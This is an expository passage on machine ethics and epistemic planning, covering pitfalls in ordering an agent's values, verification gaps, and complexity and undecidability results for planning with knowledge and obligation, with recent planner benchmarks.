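Dennis and colleagues state that their agent chooses its actions autonomously but is given its concerns and policy from outside. Small changes to the order of values can have large effects, and the two orders can both sound reasonable until someone works out what a robot would do with them. In the 2023 paper's example about toys, suppose Rob has only one toy. The original order puts each child having a toy first, then property, then equality between the children, so Rob gives the toy to one child. If equality and having a toy swap places, Rob keeps the toy and neither child gets anything. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

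An order can also be incomplete. Dennis and colleagues consider an aircraft that is in two contexts at once. In one, violating φ2 is worse than violating φ1, and in the other, violating φ3 is worse than violating φ1. Neither order compares φ2 with φ3, so the agent cannot tell which is worse to violate. They avoid this in their prototype by assuming that the aircraft is in only one context at a time and that the designer knows all the contexts in advance.

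One answer is to ask the people affected to approve the values. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that this is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Dennis's slides give an example from joint work with Martin Mose Bentzen, Felix Lindner and Michael Fisher. A smart home assigns a value of 10 to people being safe and −1 to people having to leave the house. Most residents would probably approve both numbers. But the home follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. During a fire, leaving the house is the means to safety and has a negative value, so the home will not evacuate anyone. A strict order that ranked safety above staying indoors would have led the home to evacuate them. The ethical principle therefore causes the failure here, and the residents could not have foreseen it from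 the numbers alone.

Verification also misses a bad order if it only confirms that the agent follows that order. In the first case in the 2013 aircraft paper, for example, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left and damage itself and some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. In the text, a collision with the manned aircraft is the worst outcome, and the agent turns left. But the printed program lists the ranks in reverse, almost certainly by mistake. With those ranks, continuing towards the manned aircraft is the most ethical plan, so an agent that did this would pass a check that it always chooses the most ethical plan. Dennis recommends additional "sanity checking" for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. A requirement that the aircraft never continue towards people when it could turn into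 the lights would expose the mistake, because it does not depend on the ranks.

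## How hard the reasoning is to compute

Most of the costs so far come from frameworks in which the agent knows every relevant fact. The problems get much harder when facts are missing or when the agent has to consider what others know. How much harder depends on the task:

- **Satisfiability:** could a set of formulas be true together? A hospital could use this to check that its rules do not contradict each other.
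- **Model checking:** is a formula true in a model that someone has written out? For example, does Uma know that Sam is ill in the model of her case after Ann has spoken?
- **Plan verification:** does a given plan reach the goal and respect the rules?
- **Plan existence:** is there any such plan?

Model checking for the logic of knowledge is in P. A program marks the worlds where each of the smallest parts of the formula is true, then does the same for larger parts. But this is fast only relative to the size of the model, and 20 unknown yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 worlds.

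### Satisfiability with knowledge and obligation

*Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists the cost of satisfiability for S5 knowledge:

| Whose knowledge | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

(EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps exponential in some fixed power of the input's size.)

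With one agent, nested knowledge can be simplified, since K_i K_i p is equivalent to K_i p. If Uma doesn't know p, the model needs only one world where p is false. A satisfiable formula therefore has a small model, which is a short proof that it is satisfiable. With two agents, K_a K_b K_a p does not reduce to anything simpler. Each change of agent can lead to new worlds, and a formula can force the model to branch into exponentially many. A program can still explore the branches one at a time, which takes little memory. Common knowledge involves nested knowledge of any depth, so even a single branch can become exponentially long.

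Standard deontic logic is PSPACE-complete even without a knowledge operator, because nested obligations cannot always be reduced to single ones. What ought to be so from the standpoint of an ideal world can differ from what ought to be so here. Adding the obligation operator O to a logic of one agent's knowledge therefore raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE. Adding it to a logic of several agents' knowledge leaves the complexity at PSPACE, as long as no extra law connects knowledge with obligation. Dziubiński, Verbrugge and Dunin-Kȩplicz, in *Complexity issues in multiagent logics*, found the same pattern for a logic of teamwork that combines several attitudes, though not obligation. The part of that logic that covers individuals is PSPACE-complete, like a logic with a single attitude, and the full system with group attitudes is EXPTIME-complete.

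A designer with a single agent can avoid the increase by using the same ideal worlds from every standpoint. A formula that begins with O then has the same truth value everywhere, and satisfiability stays NP-complete. But this means the agent always knows what it ought to do, so the logic can't describe someone who has never heard of a rule.

Limiting how deeply operators are nested also makes the reasoning easier to compute. The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of operators nested inside one another, so K_j r has depth 1 and the guard's duty O(K_j r ∨ K_j ¬r) has depth 2. Dziubiński and colleagues show that a fixed limit on depth reduces the complexity of the individual part of their logic to NP-complete. The rules in the earlier cases rarely exceed a depth of 3 or 4, so this limit would rarely constrain a designer.

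Laws that connect the operators can make the reasoning harder to compute than the operators themselves do. Perfect memory and a shared clock have this effect in the logic of Pacuit and colleagues once it includes common knowledge.

### Planning with missing facts

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know, for each of n patients, whether the patient has collapsed. There are then 2^n candidate worlds. As the robot acts and looks around, any non-empty set of these worlds could remain possible, so a planner may have to distinguish up to 2^(2^n) − 1 states of information. This is 15 for two patients and 4,294,967,295 for five.

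A planner that cannot observe anything needs one sequence of actions that works in every candidate. Suppose a ward alarm may be on or off, the goal is for it to be off, and the only button reverses its state. Pressing the button turns the candidates {on, off} into {off, on}, so no number of presses guarantees success. If the robot can look at the alarm first, it can succeed by pressing the button only if the alarm is on. This plan branches, as the car's best plan did.

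The three kinds of planning compare as follows:

| What the agent can observe | What the planner keeps track of | Form of the plan | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (classical planning) | One world | Sequence | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | A set of worlds | Sequence | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Some facts | A set of worlds | Branching | 2-EXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE allows exponential memory, and 2-EXPTIME allows a doubly exponential number of steps, such as 2^(2^n). Jussi Rintanen completed this comparison in 2004 with the result for partial observation and actions with unpredictable outcomes. If every outcome is predictable and only the initial facts are unknown, planning with partial observation is EXPSPACE-complete. This is still harder than classical planning, since EXPSPACE contains problems that are not in PSPACE.

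These figures assume that the designer describes the candidates compactly, for instance by saying that any combination of n facts is possible. If the designer lists a few candidates, the planner can run a separate copy of the world for each, and planning without sensing stays in PSPACE. The self-driving car had only two candidates, S0 and S1, so not knowing which one held added little computation.

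Missing facts also affect plan verification, but by how much depends on the moral rule. Suppose the plan is a fixed sequence with predictable effects, and a rule requires that the agent know the plan is permissible:

- The deontological rule looks only at the labels on the actions, so the unknown facts don't matter.
- Under do-no-harm, one candidate and one list of actions to leave out are enough to prove a violation. The check was already in co-NP and remains there.
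- To refute the claim that the car knows the side road is clear, it is enough to find one candidate that fits everything the car has seen and has people on the road. Such a check is therefore in co-NP.
- To prove that the nurse does not know the diagnosis, it is enough to find two candidates that fit the messages, one with each condition. This puts the check in NP.

For these rules, finding a plan is much harder than verifying one. With the action models of dynamic epistemic logic, verification also gets harder. An action with two events can double the number of worlds, so 30 such actions can turn one world into more than a billion. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber show in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* that verifying a plan is PSPACE-hard in this setting.

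### Why planning for several agents is undecidable

With one agent and S5 knowledge, there are only finitely many states of information for a given list of facts, so a planner can in principle search them all. The number becomes infinite when the planner has to consider what agents know about each other's knowledge. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a well-known problem about two generals, a and b, who must attack at the same time. General a has decided to attack at dawn and sends a messenger to b. The messenger could be captured on any trip, so a general who sends him cannot tell whether he arrives.

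| Messages delivered | Worlds in the model | What the generals know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | a knows the plan, and b does not |
| 1 | 3 | b knows it, but a does not know that b knows |
| 2 | 4 | a knows that b knows, but b does not know this |
| 3 | 5 | b knows that a knows that b knows |

Every delivery adds a world and a level of knowledge. The attack never becomes common knowledge, and the model can grow forever.

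Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that planning with such models is undecidable in general. They showed that a planner could be made to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. Each tape cell in use becomes a possible world, labelled with the symbol in that cell. The cell that the machine is reading also carries a label for the machine's internal state.
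2. Links between neighbouring cells alternate between two agents. If all the links belonged to one agent, every cell would have a link to every other, because S5 relations are transitive, and the order of the tape would be lost.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes an action. The product update rewrites the current cell, moves to a neighbouring one and adds a new world if the machine has reached the end of the tape.
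4. The goal is for some world to carry the label for the machine's halting state.

A plan therefore exists if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so no program can decide for every epistemic planning problem whether a plan exists.

Planning is undecidable even when problems are limited to two agents with S5 knowledge, three actions and six yes-or-no facts. Bolander and colleagues describe a later proof of this that replaces the Turing machine with a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next symbol depends on its current symbol and those of its two neighbours. The result holds even if the actions and the goal are the same in every problem and only the initial model changes.

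Aucher and Bolander proved in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that planning is undecidable for two agents with S5 knowledge, even if actions change only what the agents know. The same is true of a single agent in S4, which drops the law that an agent knows what it doesn't know. I argued earlier that this law does not suit a robot with a jammed sensor, but giving it up can make planning undecidable even for a single robot.

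A planner can still try all plans in order of length. It will eventually find a permissible plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. An agent with a moral duty to act "if there is a permissible way to do so" may therefore never find out that the duty does not apply.

### Restrictions that make planning decidable again

A planner can avoid this if its actions are simple enough. Bolander and colleagues classify planning problems by the modal depth of the actions' preconditions and effects. An action with depth 0 depends only on ordinary facts, such as whether the messenger is in a's camp, and not on what anyone knows. Their results include:

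| What the planner may use | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete |
| Separable actions that change no facts | NP-complete |
| Separable actions that can change facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Any actions, within a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions of depth 0, no change of facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions and effects of depth 0 | Decidable |
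| Preconditions of depth 1, no change of facts | Open in 2020 |
| Preconditions of depth 1, effects of depth 0 | Undecidable |
| Preconditions of depth 2, no change of facts | Undecidable |

An action is separable if no two of its events are possible in the same world. Listening through the pipe at the mine is separable, because the listener can hear the miners in A only if they are in A, and in B only if they are in B. Each world then combines with at most one event, so the model never grows. If the action also doesn't change any facts, it can only remove worlds or links. A useful plan therefore needs no more steps than there are worlds and links to remove, so the plan itself is a short proof that a plan exists.

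The assistant's messages to the nurse have this form too. The results measure complexity relative to the size of an initial model that lists every world, and if 20 facts about the patient are unknown, that list has more than a million entries. So "NP-complete" does not mean that her problem is easier than classical planning.

A puzzle from the same paper shows how a plan can consist of announcements alone. Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one. Both numbers are between 0 and 6 and differ by 1, and Anne and Bill know this. The only permitted statements are "I know your number" and "I don't know your number". If Anne has 2 and Bill has 1, this plan works:

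1. Anne says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This rules out the worlds where she has 0 or 6, since she would then know it.
2. Bill says that he knows Anne's number. He has 1, so hers was either 0 or 2, and 0 is now excluded.
3. Anne now knows that Bill has 1. If he had 3, he could not tell whether she had 2 or 4.

If the highest possible number were 2 instead of 6, no plan would work. Bill would have 1 in every world, so nothing they could say would tell him whether Anne has 0 or 2.

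The generals' messages can make the model grow without limit, but planning with them is decidable because their preconditions and effects have depth 0. Anne and Bill's announcements have preconditions about knowledge, but planning with them is also decidable because they only remove worlds. If a planner can use both kinds of action, plan existence is undecidable, even when the announcements have a depth of only 1. A designer therefore can't assume that planning will stay decidable when two sets of actions are combined, even if it is decidable with each set alone.

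This affects where a designer should put a moral rule. Suppose that Ann may go home only if Uma knows that Sam is ill. Making this a precondition for going home gives that action a precondition of depth 1, which can take the problem outside the decidable class. Putting the condition in the goal avoids this risk, because the goal can have any depth. For actions of depth 0, a program can construct a finite automaton that accepts exactly the plans that reach the goal. If the designer gives each event a numerical weight, the program can then find the plan with the lowest total weight. Bolander and colleagues also report that a program can synthesise plans for goals that combine knowledge with time, which would cover the rule that the nurse must never learn the diagnosis.

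A decidable planning problem can still take extremely long to solve. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), the known method for actions of depth 0 takes doubly exponential time if the goal has depth 1, and each further level of nesting adds another exponential.

The row marked "open" may now be settled, as Achilleos (2026) argues in a preprint, *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, that this case is also undecidable. The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem. In this puzzle, each block has one string of digits on top and another below, and the goal is to find a sequence of blocks, with repetition allowed, that gives the same string in both rows. For example, the blocks 1/10 and 01/1 together give 101 in both rows. In the planning version, some actions add blocks and store the two strings as two chains of worlds. Other actions then remove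 matching digits from the ends, and the plan succeeds if nothing is left. No program can solve all such puzzles, so if the proof is correct, no program can solve all planning problems once preconditions may include even one level of knowledge.

Another approach changes the laws of knowledge instead of the actions. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) adds a law to S5 under which K_a K_b p implies K_b K_a p. This makes planning decidable by preventing long chains of reasoning about other agents' knowledge. However, if a supervisor knows that the nurse knows the diagnosis, the nurse must know that the supervisor knows the diagnosis. The logic therefore can't describe a supervisor who has secretly discovered that the diagnosis was leaked to the nurse.

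### Simpler ways to represent knowledge

Practical planners usually avoid general models of possible worlds. In a lightweight epistemic logic, the planner treats "agent a knows whether p" as an ordinary fact that actions can add or delete. Martin Cooper, Andreas Herzig and others used such facts for planning in 2016. This suits the hospital's duty well, because it requires knowing whether Mary is having a heart attack. But an agent in such a logic cannot know that one of two independent facts is true without knowing which.

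*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that allows nested beliefs up to a fixed depth. The planner takes the viewpoint of one agent and stores statements such as "Ann believes that Uma considers it possible that Sam is well". Each statement is a string of belief operators in front of a single fact or its negation. Statements can't contain "or", and there are finitely many of them, so a program can turn each one into an ordinary fact for a classical planner.

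With five facts and three agents, there are 10 statements without any belief operator. Each further level multiplies the number by 6, because the modeller can choose any of the three agents and either "believes" or "considers possible". Before removing redundant statements, this gives:

| Maximum depth of belief | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 430 |
| 3 | 2,590 |

The compiler adds effects to each action so that the statements stay consistent. For example, if an action makes Uma believe that Sam is ill, the action must also delete "Uma considers it possible that Sam is well". Muise and colleagues prove that a program can query and update a consistent set of such statements in polynomial time. An existing classical planner then searches for a plan. The beliefs can be false, so this approach can describe Alice's mistaken view of what Bethany knows.

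Without "or", the planner cannot fully represent what the nurse knows. After hearing that the dose is 10 mg, she knows that the patient has either condition G with normal kidneys or condition H with reduced kidney function, but no statement of the permitted form can express this. If the assistant then plans to send her the kidney result, the planner will record that she learns about the kidneys but not that she can work out the diagnosis. The modeller has to add that inference by hand. The hospital's duty to know whether Mary is having a heart attack also contains an "or", so it too needs special treatment.

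The planner also plans as if it controlled every agent's actions. It can therefore find a plan in which Ann tells Uma and Uma treats Sam, but it does not check whether Uma would treat him.

The models of the car and the trolley use answer set programming, which limits the problem in another way. Deciding whether a program has an answer set is NP-complete if the rules contain no variables and no "or" in their conclusions. To stay within this limit, the designer fixes a maximum number of steps and usually lists the candidate worlds. If the solver finds no permissible plan of ten steps, there may still be one of eleven. A step limit alone isn't enough, because bounded planning with action models is PSPACE-complete. Unless NP equals PSPACE, these planning problems can't all be translated into answer set programs of this kind in polynomial time.

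### Duties that an agent could not work out

The simplified planners can underestimate what an agent is able to infer. Standard epistemic logic overestimates it by assuming logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, however long the derivation.

Suppose Uma has read a patient's test results and all the safety rules for a drug. Together they imply that the drug would kill him, but the proof takes hundreds of steps. The drug is fatal in every world compatible with what she has read, so under the logic she knows this and has a duty to withhold it. She may have no way to work this out before he needs treatment. Even with ordinary yes-or-no facts, deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements is co-NP-complete. The laws that limit subjective duties to what the agent can knowingly do don't solve this problem, because they rely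 on the same ideal notion of knowledge.

Omniscience also distorts duties about other people's knowledge. For example, an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it normally determine the original text, although finding that text may take longer than anyone can wait. An ideal reasoner who received both would know the text, so the privacy policy of Aucher and colleagues would forbid the Sender to send even a securely encrypted address. A duty to inform becomes too easy to fulfil, because an assistant that sent the nurse hundreds of equations would count as having told her the dose if the equations had only one solution.

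Emiliano Lorini, one of the authors of the work on ranking plans by values, has developed a logic that distinguishes beliefs an agent has explicitly from those that merely follow. It gives each agent a belief base, which is a set of formulas, and defines two operators:

- △_i p, "i explicitly believes p", is true if and only if p is in i's belief base.
- □_i p, "i implicitly believes p", is true if and only if p is true in every state that satisfies all the formulas in i's belief base.

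If Uma's belief base contains "Sam has a fever" and "if Sam has a fever, he needs treatment", she implicitly believes that Sam needs treatment. She explicitly believes it only if "Sam needs treatment" is also in her base. Agents are therefore still logically omniscient, but only in their implicit beliefs.

A belief base can also be much shorter than a list of worlds. If there are 20 yes-or-no facts and an agent knows just one of them, a list of its possible worlds has 524,288 entries, while its base needs only one formula. The planner still has to compute the agent's implicit beliefs when it needs them, so the shorter description doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

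If duties depend on explicit belief, Uma no longer has to act on a conclusion she could not reach. But an agent can then escape a duty by refusing to think, just as Uma could by not opening the door. She could leave "Sam needs treatment" out of her base even though it follows in one step from two formulas already in it. One answer is to treat inference as an action that adds a conclusion to the base and takes time. A rule could then require Uma to check a drug against the patient's known allergies before prescribing it, without requiring her to derive everything that follows from his file. For confidentiality, the designer would need to estimate how much reasoning the other person can do, since that person may have more time or a faster computer than the planner expects.

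### Recent planner benchmarks

*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) tests whether a graph neural network, a type of machine learning model for data with a network structure, can guide the search for epistemic plans. The results for one of its configurations include these from two families of problems:

| Problem | Steps in the plan | Search nodes | Time |
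|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble B2 | 5 | 14 | 0.26 s |
| Assemble B6 | 5 | 14 | 0.80 s |
| Assemble B8 | 5 | 14 | 24.7 s |
| Assemble B9 | 5 | 14 | 296 s |
| Assemble B10 | No plan found | Not reported | Timed out |
| CC_2_2_3, 3-step version | 3 | 9 | 0.11 s |
| CC_2_2_3, 5-step version | 5 | 17 | 0.27 s |
| CC_2_2_3, 7-step version | 7 | 163 | 2.4 s |
| CC_2_2_3, 8-step version | 8 | 1,327 | 18.2 s |

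The Assemble and CC problems become hard for different reasons. In the Assemble problems from B2 to B9, the planner always finds a five-step plan after 14 nodes, but the search time increases more than a thousandfold. Better guidance would hardly help, because almost all the extra time must go into processing each node. In the CC problems, the number of nodes grows along with the time, so good guidance matters more. On the seven-step version, another configuration took 215 seconds and 33,837 nodes to find a plan that was one step longer.

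*Ego2World* (2026) tests language models instead of logic-based planners. The researchers turned cooking videos into simulated worlds where an agent has to act on what it has observed so far. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each attempted 105 tasks in these worlds. The paper compares the models on whether they achieved their goals and how they used remembered information.

Neither set of results measures whether a plan broke a moral rule. Benninger's Sokoban tests did include such a rule, but the player knew the whole board.
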